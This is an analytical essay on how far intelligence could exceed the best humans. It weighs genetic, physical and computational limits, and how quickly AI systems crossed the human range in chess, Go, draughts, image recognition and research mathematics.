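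He guesses that von Neumann was at +6 SD and supports this with anecdotes, some of which are among the least reliable. In the coin-toss model, von Neumann would have had about 5,300 favourable variants, compared with 5,000 for the average person and 10,000 for the best possible one. If 100 billion people have ever lived, the most capable of them would be at only about +6.7 SD on the bell curve. The chance of getting all 10,000 is one in 10^3010. So if the model is right, we should not expect to have met anyone much more capable than von Neumann, even though human genes allow it.

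Geneticists have good evidence that many genetic variants each have a small effect on intelligence. *Genome-wide association meta-analysis in 269,867 individuals* (Savage et al., 2018) linked 205 regions of the genome to intelligence, and Hsu writes in *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (Nautilus) that no variant then known changed IQ by as much as one point. Hsu's figure of 10,000 is much less certain. He got it by comparing the DNA of several thousand people and estimating how many extra differences go with a gap of one standard deviation in ability. His estimate was about 40, but he put the random error at 50 to 100.

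The assumption that both versions are equally common makes a large difference to the result. Hsu's own data suggest that most of these variants are fairly rare and harmful, so the average person already has the better version at most places. If the worse version has frequency $q$, the best combination stands $\sqrt{nq/(1-q)}$ SD above average. For 10,000 variants this gives:

| Frequency of the worse version | Best combination | IQ |
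|---|---|---|
| 50% | +100 SD | 1,600 |
| 10% | +33 SD | 600 |
| 1% | +10 SD | 250 |

Hsu estimates the frequency of harmful variants at 10 to 20%, which implies 33 to 50 SD instead of 100. Unequal effects would lower the figure further. These SDs also measure only genetic differences between people. If genes account for half the variance in IQ, the 33 SD in the middle row equal about 24 SD of IQ, and the 10 SD in the bottom row equal about 7, only slightly more than the +6 SD that Hsu gives von Neumann. The argument that intelligence could go far beyond von Neumann's therefore depends on how common the harmful variants are.

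### Whether the effects keep adding up

In Hsu's example with a frequency of 10%, the average person has 1,000 harmful variants. Someone at +3 SD has about 900, someone at −3 SD has about 1,100, and the best combination has none. Researchers can check that effects add up among people with 900 to 1,100 variants. Hsu then extends the line to zero, which is ten times as far from the average as the data reach.

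There are two reasons to expect the effects of gene variants on intelligence to simply add up. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, so natural selection works mainly on variants that help regardless of which other variants a person has. Rare variants also seldom occur together. If two harmful variants each have a frequency of 10% and have an unusual effect in combination, only about 1% of people have both. This explains why addition works for ordinary people even if genes interact strongly, but it doesn't guarantee that addition would work for genomes unlike any that have existed.

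Hsu's best evidence about unusual genomes comes from farming. Over more than 100 generations, breeders selected one strain of maize for high oil content and another for low, and the two ended up 32 of the original population's standard deviations apart. The high strain's rise above the original plants was smaller than that. Farm chickens lay almost one egg a day, while wild chickens lay about one a month, and probably no wild chicken ever came close to the farm rate.

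These examples show that the best individual in a natural population can be far below what its genes allow. They also show a physical ceiling, because a hen needs about a day to form an egg, so breeders cannot raise egg production much further, however many favourable variants remain. Fast-growing meat chickens often go lame or develop heart trouble, even though breeders work one generation at a time and discard animals that do badly. Hsu's calculation instead goes to the best combination in one step.

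In *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube*, the biologist PZ Myers (2016) mainly objects that choosing genes for intelligence would have side effects. He compares it to choosing every part of a car, including the seats and the steering, only for its effect on speed. Genes affect more than one trait, so a variant that helps the brain may harm the heart. Myers also claims that most differences in intelligence come from education and opportunity. The twin studies that Hsu cites are evidence against this, at least for people with decent schooling. The IQs of identical twins who grew up apart correlated at 0.77, compared with only 0.05 for unrelated children adopted into the same family. But Myers's objection about side effects doesn't depend on his claim about education and opportunity.

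In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) also warn that an embryo edited for a very large change in any trait might not survive. They calculated the effects of editing many variants in an embryo at once, which they think may become possible in about 30 years. Editing five places in the genome would lower LDL cholesterol by about five SD, because rare variants with large protective effects exist. Ten edits would lower blood pressure by only about one SD. The researchers accept that editing could produce people many SD from the current average, and that someone might use it on intelligence.

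Combining many favourable variants may also overshoot the optimum. Suppose many of them increase the number of connections between neurons, and a typical brain has slightly too few. Each variant would help a typical person, but a brain with all of them might have far too many connections.

Hsu admits that it is "not at all clear that IQ scores have any meaning" at 1,000. An IQ score is a rank within a population, and there is no population in which someone could hold that rank. Oil content and egg counts have units, so a breeder can say how much a strain has improved. Hsu prefers the Soviet physicist Lev Landau's scale for ranking theorists, on which each whole step down means ten times the impact. Landau gave Einstein 0.5, and Hsu thinks the scale could extend well below that. The scale measures what people accomplish, but nobody knows how its steps correspond to standard deviations of IQ.

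Hsu's more modest claim, that human genes could produce people much more intelligent than von Neumann, is less vulnerable to these objections than the figure of 100 SD. Intelligence 8 or 10 SD above the mean would be much closer to the observed range, and breeders have moved traits in other species further than that beyond their original range.

### The genes of very high scorers

Hsu's argument assumes that the most able people carry more of the same favourable genetic variants found in everyone else. If their ability came from rare variants that other people lack, adding up the effects of ordinary variants would not predict what the best combination could do. In *A genome-wide association study for extremely high intelligence*, Zabaneh and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption by comparing 1,238 people from the top 0.03% of the population for intelligence with 8,172 people not selected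 for intelligence. They looked for variants that were more common in the first group and checked whether the same variants predict IQ in the ordinary range.

Mostly the same genetic variants affect extremely high and ordinary intelligence. The *genetic correlation* between the two, which is 1 if the same variants matter in the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.86. A genetic score calculated from the study's results predicted 1.6% of the differences in intelligence among 3,414 ordinary people. That is very little, but scores from studies with far larger samples had done about as well. Three variants in one gene seemed to be linked to extremely high intelligence, but they showed no effect in earlier studies of ordinary IQ or education.

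In twin studies, intelligence is about as heritable among high scorers as among other people. Plomin and Deary, in *Genetics and intelligence differences*, report that among 11,000 pairs of twins, heritability was 0.50 in the top 15% and 0.55 in the rest. They also describe a Swedish study by Shakeshaft, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2015), *Thinking positively*, which used the military tests of 3 million young men and found no difference in heritability between the top 4% and the rest.

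Zabaneh and colleagues give their extreme group a mean IQ of about 170, which seems too high because the top 0.03% of a bell curve would average about 155. A related paper, *Fine mapping genetic associations between the HLA region and extremely high intelligence*, describes people from the same top 0.03% as having IQs above 147. Whether the group's average is 155 or 170, it falls well short of +6 SD, and von Neumann could have had a mutation that no study would detect. Still, nothing in these results supports Hans Bethe's idea that a brain like von Neumann's might indicate a superior species. More likely, he had an unusually good set of ordinary genes.

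### Repairing a brain and redesigning it

If most genetic variants that affect intelligence are harmful, a very able person may have fewer harmful variants than other people. *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation* (Spain, Pedroso and colleagues, 2015) found some evidence for this in variants that alter proteins. No single variant was reliably associated with very high intelligence. But among the variants with at least a weak link to it, fewer rare ones raised ability than chance would produce, as expected if rare variants do more harm than good.

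Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, uses an analogy to dispute the argument that, since people with nearly identical brains differ so much, small changes in design may have large effects. Someone has a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, but some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. The slow ones have broken fuel tanks, which a mechanic could fix in an afternoon. An inventor whose home-made car has just reached two miles an hour should not expect to catch up with the fast ones as quickly, because the slow rocket cars, unlike the home-made car, already contain nearly all the design work.

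A simple calculation shows why people would differ however hard it is to improve the brain. Suppose that each child is born with $U$ new harmful mutations on average, and that each mutation reduces a person's expected number of children by a fraction $s$. If people carry $m$ such mutations on average, each generation gains $U$ and loses about $sm$. The two balance when

$$m=\frac{U}{s}.$$

If each child had one new mutation and each mutation carried a 1% disadvantage, people would carry about 100 on average, and their abilities would vary with the number they carried. The mutation rate and the size of the disadvantage do not depend on how hard it would be to design a better brain, so AI Impacts concludes that the spread of human ability is poor evidence about that difficulty. Grace allows that the spread would be informative if the damage a typical mutation does were closely related to the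 effort of designing an improvement.

Hsu's argument and the mutation argument fit together fairly well. His best combination would be a human brain with every known kind of fault repaired, and since everyone has many faults, such a brain might be far better than von Neumann's. But repairing faults only brings a brain up to the limit of its existing design. Comparisons between people cannot show how much better a different design could be. Grace thinks machines far beyond human ability are likely, but for other reasons.

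### Barely clever enough

Another argument is based on when humans built civilisations. In an online discussion of an essay by DragonGod, one commenter reasoned that people today have much the same mental abilities as people of 20,000 years ago, so on the timescale of evolution, our ancestors built civilisations almost as soon as the cleverest of them could. Slightly less intelligent species had lived for millions of years without doing so. The commenter concluded that humans must be about as stupid as a species can be and still build a civilisation. The commenter compared us to the first amphibian that crawled onto a beach, whose descendants became far better at living on land.

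Humans may have been intelligent enough for civilisation long before they had one, so we are not necessarily at the minimum intelligence it requires. Modern humans lived as hunter-gatherers for well over 100,000 years, and then people in several separate parts of the world took up farming within a few thousand years of each other, soon after the last ice age ended. They are unlikely to have all become more intelligent at once. A warmer and steadier climate, or a slow accumulation of knowledge, would explain the timing better.

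Even if the typical human has only the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilisation, that doesn't show how much more intelligent a mind could be. The first amphibians' descendants became better at walking, but someone who had seen only the first amphibians could not have known how much better. The argument also concerns the species as a whole, so von Neumann could have been near the maximum for any mind even if the average person is near the minimum.

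Evolution stops increasing a trait when its drawbacks, such as a greater need for food, dangerous births or long childhoods, outweigh its benefit in surviving children. For intelligence, that can happen far below the highest level physics allows. This weakens one reason for believing that humans are as intelligent as a mind can be, which Myers raises by asking why intelligence has not visibly improved in the last 100,000 years if it is so useful.

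DragonGod believes that people are *universal learners*, who can understand anything given enough time and paper. A machine could then be faster and have a larger working memory, but it could not have thoughts that we are incapable of having. If that is right, von Neumann had already reached the limit on quality of thought, but not on speed. Another commenter asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 is a universal learner, then asked the same about 80 and 90. If the ability appears gradually, it is hard to see why it would be complete in humans rather than keep increasing beyond them. DragonGod later accepted that a machine able to pursue many trains of thought at once might differ enormously from us.

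### What holds a brain back

The limits on a human brain are easier to measure than the limits on intelligence.

| Limit | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 20 watts | A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much as 5 million brains |
| Size | About 1.35 litres | A building, or several |
| Signal speed | About 100 metres a second in fast nerve fibres | Up to about 200,000 kilometres a second in a cable |
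| Working life | Perhaps 50 years, after 20 of education | No fixed limit, and a copy keeps what the original learned |

Some of these limits no longer apply even to people. The brain's twenty watts comes to about 410 kilocalories a day, roughly a fifth of what an adult eats. Doubling that would have been a serious burden for a hunter-gatherer, but most people in rich countries could easily get the extra food. A larger head makes birth more dangerous, though surgeons can now deliver babies by caesarean section. Both limits help explain why evolution stopped enlarging the brain, but neither is a law of physics.

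Signal speed limits how large a brain can be without slowing communication between its parts. A fast nerve signal needs about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide, and would need ten times as long if the brain were ten times as wide. In 1.5 milliseconds, a signal in a cable travels 300 kilometres, so a machine could be far larger than a brain without longer delays.

A larger brain might not be much more intelligent, however. Brain-scan studies usually find a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 between brain size and IQ. At 0.25, size accounts for about 6% of the variance in IQ, and someone whose brain is 2 SD larger than average would be expected to score 7 or 8 points above average. Part of this effect may come from good nutrition or other factors that improve both. Men's brains are about 10% larger than women's on average, without a matching difference in IQ. Einstein's brain was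 slightly lighter than the average man's. There seems to be no record of the weight of von Neumann's brain.

If size did cause the difference, and the correlation of 0.25 held at any size, doubling the brain would add only about 38 IQ points. The SD of brain size is roughly a tenth of the average, so a doubled brain is 10 SD larger, which predicts a gain of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 SD. Like Hsu's extrapolation, this one is weak because it goes far outside the observed range. But it suggests that a human brain's wiring and the health of its cells matter more than its volume, and a machine's makers would have to get the equivalents right as well.

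Machines have limits of their own. They also need energy and give off heat, and no signal can travel faster than light. The laws of thermodynamics set a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which at body temperature is

$$kT\ln 2\approx 3\times10^{-21}\text{ joules}.$$

With 20 watts, an ideal computer could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. The connections in a brain probably pass on no more than about 10^15 signals a second. Even if each signal were equivalent to erasing a thousand bits, the brain would be several thousand times less efficient than physics allows. No existing computer comes close to the minimum energy per erased bit either, and a machine that did would still need to use its operations well. Physical law allows far more computation than the human brain performs, but we cannot infer from this how much better the thinking would be.

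### Limits on any mind

Some problems would remain hard for any mind, however fast. Suppose an engineer wants the best combination of 100 optional parts and can find it only by trying every combination. There are 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years. A machine a thousand times faster could handle 110 parts in the same time, since each extra part doubles the work and 2^10 is about a thousand.

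Mathematicians believe, though nobody has proved it, that many practical problems have no fast method that always finds the exact answer. Researchers can often work around this, because a nearly perfect answer is often easy to find and good enough, and many real problems have a structure that allows a shortcut. Von Neumann was good at noticing such shortcuts, and a better mind might notice more of them, but extra intelligence helps very little where no shortcut exists.

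Prediction has a similar limit. In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow by a constant factor in each period of time. If $\delta$ is the error in the first measurement, $\Delta$ the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, and $d$ the time in which an error doubles, the forecast fails after a time

$$T=d\,\log_2\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. The real gain would be smaller because very small disturbances grow faster, and meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. A superb forecaster could correct the faults in today's models but could not forecast beyond this limit. If politics behaves at all like the weather, von Neumann might not have been able to predict whether a nuclear war was coming, even if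 he had been more intelligent.

A mind may also lack the data it needs. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the writer Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading everything published so far, because the necessary experiments have not been done and can go no faster than the living cells they study. He adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider.

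Thinking can't replace evidence, but it can reduce how much evidence a scientist needs. Suppose that one of 1,000 hypotheses is true and that each experiment takes a month and gives a yes-or-no answer. A scientist who tests the hypotheses one at a time will need about 500 months on average, or 42 years. One who can design experiments that each rule out half the remaining hypotheses will need ten months. No mind can reliably do it in fewer than ten experiments, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 cases. So intelligence could speed up this search about fiftyfold, and after that only faster or more informative experiments would help. Scientists can also get more from existing evidence, as Einstein did when his theory of gravity explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades.

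Finally, some tasks have a best possible score, and greater intelligence may give no advantage over an opponent or a method that is already perfect. Programmers solved checkers in 2007, so a computer can now play it without ever losing. Von Neumann's minimax theorem describes limits of this kind. In the coin game, even a superintelligent Anna could not average more than 20 cents a round against a competent Ben. Most research problems are very different from these games, and research has no known best score.

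### More than one dimension

Kelly's more basic objection is that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, because intelligence consists of many abilities that do not lie on a single scale from a mouse to Einstein. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is not cleverer than a person. He adds that engineering always involves trade-offs, so specialised minds will always beat a general-purpose one at their own tasks. He also argues that intelligence must have a maximum, because nothing else in physics is infinite, and that we have no evidence that humans are not already at it.

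Even if intelligence has a maximum, it may be far above the human level. The speed of light is a finite limit, for example, but it is about 3 million times the speed of a fast nerve signal. The argument that mental abilities trade off against each other is stronger when resources are fixed. A brain that has to fit inside a skull may have to give up some memory to gain another ability, but a machine's owner can add hardware for both. Even among people, whose skulls are similar in size, those who are strong in one mental ability tend to be strong in others.

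Minds can be compared without a single scale. If one mind does better than another at every task that matters for some purpose, it is better for that purpose, however the tasks are weighted. Kelly concedes that artificial minds will "exceed us in many dimensions", though he expects that no single one will do everything better than we do. But a machine that surpassed people at finding proofs, choosing experiments and spotting errors would be a better scientist even if it did worse at tasks unrelated to research.

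Some of the most useful abilities may also come from combining fields. A participant in the discussion of DragonGod's essay said that he knew software and linear algebra but nothing about chemistry, law or geology, and that other people had different gaps. Great scientists have had gaps too, as von Neumann did in topology. A single machine could know all of these fields and find connections that no team of specialists would notice.

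Kelly's objection still has some force if lacking one ability can make the others much less useful, as in Shockley's model of research. A machine with such a weakness could leave that part of the work to people, but their speed would then limit how fast the whole work could go.

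## How AI systems have passed through the human range

Physical law allows minds far more capable than a human brain, but that doesn't show how hard it is to build one or how long it would take. Better evidence comes from tasks in which machines have already gone from beginner level to outperforming the best person.

### From a mouse to Einstein

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a diagram of intelligence he used to draw in his lectures. It showed a long line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end, and a lot of empty space to their right. He thought most people instead picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other.

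Yudkowsky's main reason was the design of the brain. He argued that Einstein's brain had the same parts as the village idiot's, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences, while the step from a chimpanzee's brain to either of them is far larger. He also thought human brains are badly suited to science because they evolved for hunting and for arguing over who gets more of the meat. People need full concentration just to multiply two three-digit numbers. At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be "way off on the right" on a scale of intelligence. Yudkowsky was speechless because he had grown up on stories about brains the size of planets, though he admits that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy.

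The line has no units, so the spacing depends on what is measured. Einstein and the village idiot are close together in brain anatomy but very far apart in contributions to physics. AI Impacts is most interested in a third measure, the effort it takes to build a machine at each level. The argument about harmful mutations implies that anatomy is a poor guide to that effort.

People have read two claims into the diagram: that minds could be far more intelligent than Einstein, and that AI would get from the village idiot to Einstein very quickly. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* illustrates the second claim with a machine that reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, and then might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. The claims are independent. Machines could take fifty years to reach Einstein's level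 and then go far beyond it, or cross the human range in a day and stop just above it.

In 2025 somebody tweeted that the claim of a "tiny gap" between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of youthful idealism. He added that it was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years, and that machines had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. After readers on a forum argued about what he had conceded, he confirmed that he had been wrong about how long it would take to get from one level to the other, and said he had not been talking about the size of the space above Einstein.

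So Yudkowsky gave up the strong form of his claim about speed and kept the claim about room. The size of this concession depends on what he originally meant. He once predicted a sudden rise in AI capability over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and a former colleague remembered the claim similarly. Others pointed out that the essay gives no times. Five years is much longer than a few weeks, though still faster than progress in chess.

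### How long the crossing took

AI Impacts has tried to date the crossing for several tasks:

| Task | Machine at a beginner's level | Machine at the level of the best people | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |
| Draughts (checkers) | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38, and at least 33 |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

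The start date for chess is rather uncertain because it comes from a graph without sources. The end date depends on what counts as surpassing people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match, but one match doesn't prove that a machine is the stronger player overall. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) therefore uses 2006, when a program called Rybka was rated higher than any person has ever been.

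The end date for Go needs a similar argument, because DeepMind's program AlphaGo played only three games against the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, when it beat him in May 2017. In October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the version he had faced. If the May version would have beaten Ke Jie in more than 11% of games, which hardly anyone would doubt after the match, the October version would probably beat him more than half the time. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, concludes that 2017 is a reasonable date.

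In 1962 a draughts program by Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, beat a man whom the company wrongly described as a former state champion. He didn't win that title until four years later. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* gives 33 years as the shortest likely time for programs to go from beginner level to beating the best human players, but describes its data as somewhat unreliable.

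Go programs improved slowly for decades, then went from strong amateur to champion in six months. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Most of the human range lies below the level of a strong amateur, so those six months cover only the top of it. Alexander once used Go as evidence that machines cross the human range quickly, but he changed his mind when he saw the record from the earlier decades.

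One of Alexander's readers suggested why progress in chess was so gradual. Early programs searched through sequences of moves. If each position allows about 30 moves, a program that examines all of them needs about 30 times as much computing to look one move further ahead. Real programs skip many of the possibilities, but the computing required still multiplies with each extra move, so exponential growth in computing power produced only steady improvement in play. AlphaGo, by contrast, had learned which moves were worth considering. The time AI takes to cross the human range therefore depends on the method and on how fast computers improve, and isn't a fixed property of the range.

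The three years for photographs are not really comparable with the decades for games. For the level of an untrained person, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) relied on five volunteers, whose median score was 81%. The trained level came from one person who had practised on a few hundred pictures and then got 5.1% wrong on a test of 1,500. Chess champions practise for decades, and millions of people compete to become one. Nobody competes at labelling photographs, so the true human range is probably wider. Even the end date is shaky. The machine that passed the trained person in 2015 had an error rate of 4.5%, and chance alone could move the human figure by

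$$\sqrt{\frac{0.051\times0.949}{1500}}\approx0.6\text{ percentage points},$$

which is the whole of the machine's lead.

Alexander proposed that Hofstadter might have been right about where to put Einstein. On a made-up scale of "zoological IQ", a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A research programme that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's level would need another 45 to reach Einstein's at the same pace. Alexander did not find this entirely reassuring, because if evolution got from 20 to 200 in a few million years, which is very little time for evolution, then intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. His example shows that a wide range of human intelligence does not imply that the smartest humans are near the limit.

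### The room above the champion

Chess ratings also show how far the best human can be from what is possible. The *Elo* system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should score, on average,

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Unlike a difference in IQ, a rating difference therefore has a definite meaning in wins and draws.

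In chess, a beginner is rated about 800 and an average player about 1500. The highest rating any person has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558. Human and computer ratings are only roughly comparable, but on these figures Carlsen at his peak would have scored about two points in 100 games against the program. The program was 676 points above him, about a third of the gap between a beginner and Carlsen.

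Reaching the level of the best human doesn't seem to have changed how fast chess programs improved. They gained about 43 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2006, while they were crossing the human range, and about 47 a year over the next 14 years. In Go, the 89 wins in 100 games correspond to a gain of about 360 Elo points, which AlphaGo's makers achieved in five months.

In draughts, by contrast, the best human player was probably close to the ceiling, meaning that a perfect opponent would seldom have defeated him. Marion Tinsley, the world champion, was far better than any other human player. When he played a program called Chinook in 1994, all six games were drawn before he withdrew because of illness, and a draw is also the result of perfect play by both sides. A machine could still surpass him at beating weak players. Draughts is a much simpler game than chess, which suggests that the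 best humans are nearest to the ceiling on tasks that leave the least to discover.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, because people in general are bad at it and he is much less bad than the rest. They use him to support a broader claim. They think human intelligence is specialised for tasks that mattered to survival rather than general, and that people overlook this because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

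They also report an objection by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who defend a version of DragonGod's idea that people are universal learners. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people never have enough time, memory or attention. For example, suppose a chess program examines 10 million positions a second for one minute. Carlsen might be able to choose the same move by imitating the program with pencil and paper, but at one position a minute, without sleeping, he would need about 1,100 years.

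The Carlsen example is good evidence that the most gifted person alive can be far below the ceiling, but weaker evidence that von Neumann was far below it in mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues write that it is no longer particularly difficult to create a program much stronger than Carlsen, but programmers took half a century to learn how. They also use the example to argue for specialised systems, whereas recent successes in mathematics have come largely from general-purpose models.

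### What games leave out

Games suit machines unusually well. The rules are fixed and complete, so a program can simulate the whole activity, and each game ends in a clear result. A program can therefore play millions of games against itself, find out at once which choices led to wins, and adjust. A scientist may wait months for an experiment and years to learn whether an idea was any good. Scientists also have to choose which problem to work on, which game players don't, and that choice can matter more than the skill that goes into solving it.

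Mathematics falls between games and experimental science. It needs no laboratory, and the rules of logic are fixed. Lean, a language for writing proofs, makes it even more like a game, because software can check every step of a proof written in Lean and reject any that does not follow. A model can then produce thousands of bad arguments without harm, because the check filters them out. But passing the check does not show that a theorem was worth proving, and someone still has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one mathematicians care about.

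Unlike chess programs, language models reached the human range by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. One participant in the 2025 discussion thought this explained why they reached roughly human ability so quickly and then improved more slowly, because text by ordinary people is plentiful but there is little from which a model could learn to think like Einstein. Another denied that their improvement had slowed. A third thought that the models made up for mediocre intelligence with vast knowledge. People, for example, improve far more than programs do from playing a thousand games of chess. That may be a real difference in ability, though someone else answered that researchers had hardly tried to make programs learn from so few games, because they can generate as many as they like.

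### From contest problems to open ones

A few years ago AI systems struggled with basic mathematics. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that in July 2025 one of the company's general-purpose models scored 35 of the 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The human contestants whose careers Agarwal and Gaule traced had averaged 16 points. It was uncertain whether such a score was as good a sign of research ability in a machine as it is in a teenager.

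In this case better results on research-level mathematics followed within about a year. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress. The best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6%, on a corrected set of problems, in September 2026. That is close to the maximum, so the test has little room to show further improvement. Its problems also have known answers that a computer can check, so a high score shows only that a system can solve problems somebody else has already posed and solved.

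Open problems are a harder test. Epoch ran several models with a fixed budget on 68 unsolved problems left by Paul Erdős, and the best model solved two. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which includes solutions to two Erdős problems about networks of points and lines. Employees helped write the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, but the company says its model produced the mathematical arguments.

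On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published what it judged significant. The number of groups is about 9% of the number of problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive subscription service. The company also published the number of attempts. Admirers of human geniuses seldom report that number, and nobody knows how many of the problems people put to von Neumann went unanswered.

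One of the claimed results is in a field that von Neumann founded with Francis Murray. They showed how to build a ring of operators from a *free group*, the set of all words spelled with some letters and their inverses, where the only rule is that a letter cancels its inverse. Since the 1940s, nobody had been able to decide whether two letters give the same ring as three. The model produced a manuscript with a claimed answer, which specialists have yet to confirm.

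### The Navier–Stokes proof

The best-documented case is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. If $u$ is the velocity of the fluid at each point, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity and $f$ any outside force, the equations are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=\nu\,\Delta u-\nabla p+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0.$$

The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must keep moving smoothly, or whether its speed can become infinite at some point. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer. According to The Week's *Proof*, the mathematician Alain Connes said at the time that these problems were "totally inaccessible to computers".

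On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that a fluid's speed can become infinite under the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI had about 10,000 AI agents work on the problem together. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that they found a proof in 88 hours, sent one another almost 5 million messages, and probably cost several million dollars to run. If all of them ran throughout, they worked about 880,000 hours in total, or 440 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean.

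The agents did not start from nothing. Two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the main strategy, which hardly anyone else was using. They built a solution out of infinitely many layers, each of them well behaved, which together make the fluid's speed infinite. The difficulty was the outside force. Each layer needs a smooth force, and the prize rules require the total to be smooth as well, but infinitely many smooth pieces can add up to something jagged. For example, every term of

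$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{\sin(4^n t)}{2^n}$$

is a smooth wave. Each wave is half as tall as the one before, so the sum is finite, but each is also twice as steep, and the total has no definite slope anywhere. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could not avoid this kind of roughness. The agents' contribution was to find layers whose forces add up smoothly.

OpenAI also had a hint. It tried the problem because of a rumour that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival AI company, had solved a Millennium problem with the help of AI. They had actually solved closely related problems. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI's staff or agents may have benefited from the work he and Alpöge did with OpenAI's models. OpenAI denies this. The dispute is unresolved, so it is unclear how independent the proof was.

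Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. That seems fair, but the last step was evidently not routine, because the two men who knew the method best had spent years on it without finding a smooth force.

### What mathematicians have checked

Mathematicians had examined only part of this work by the end of November 2026. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one manuscript's argument contained a sign error and that the other two depended on that argument. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company revised another 14 to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4%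 of the total, but they reflect only the errors that people noticed almost immediately. The rate could be much higher among the manuscripts without a Lean proof. The group of mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results.

The Navier–Stokes proof has held up fairly well. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version does not match the written paper. Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem by a different argument, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two proofs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the company does not intend to claim the prize.

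Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes three more results that OpenAI announced on 26 October. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn round, to every dimension. Another claims that the *exponential time hypothesis* is false. The hypothesis implies that, for a standard type of logic puzzle with $n$ yes-or-no unknowns, the time any method needs in the worst case grows at least like $c^n$, for some fixed $c$ above 1. If it is false, some problems that seemed to require an exponential search are easier than most experts believed, and the limits on what any mind could compute are a little looser. The search could still take far too long in practice.

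The third result is a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. This is part of another Millennium problem. OpenAI has given the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it. Nobody else can check the claim, so for now it is very weak evidence.

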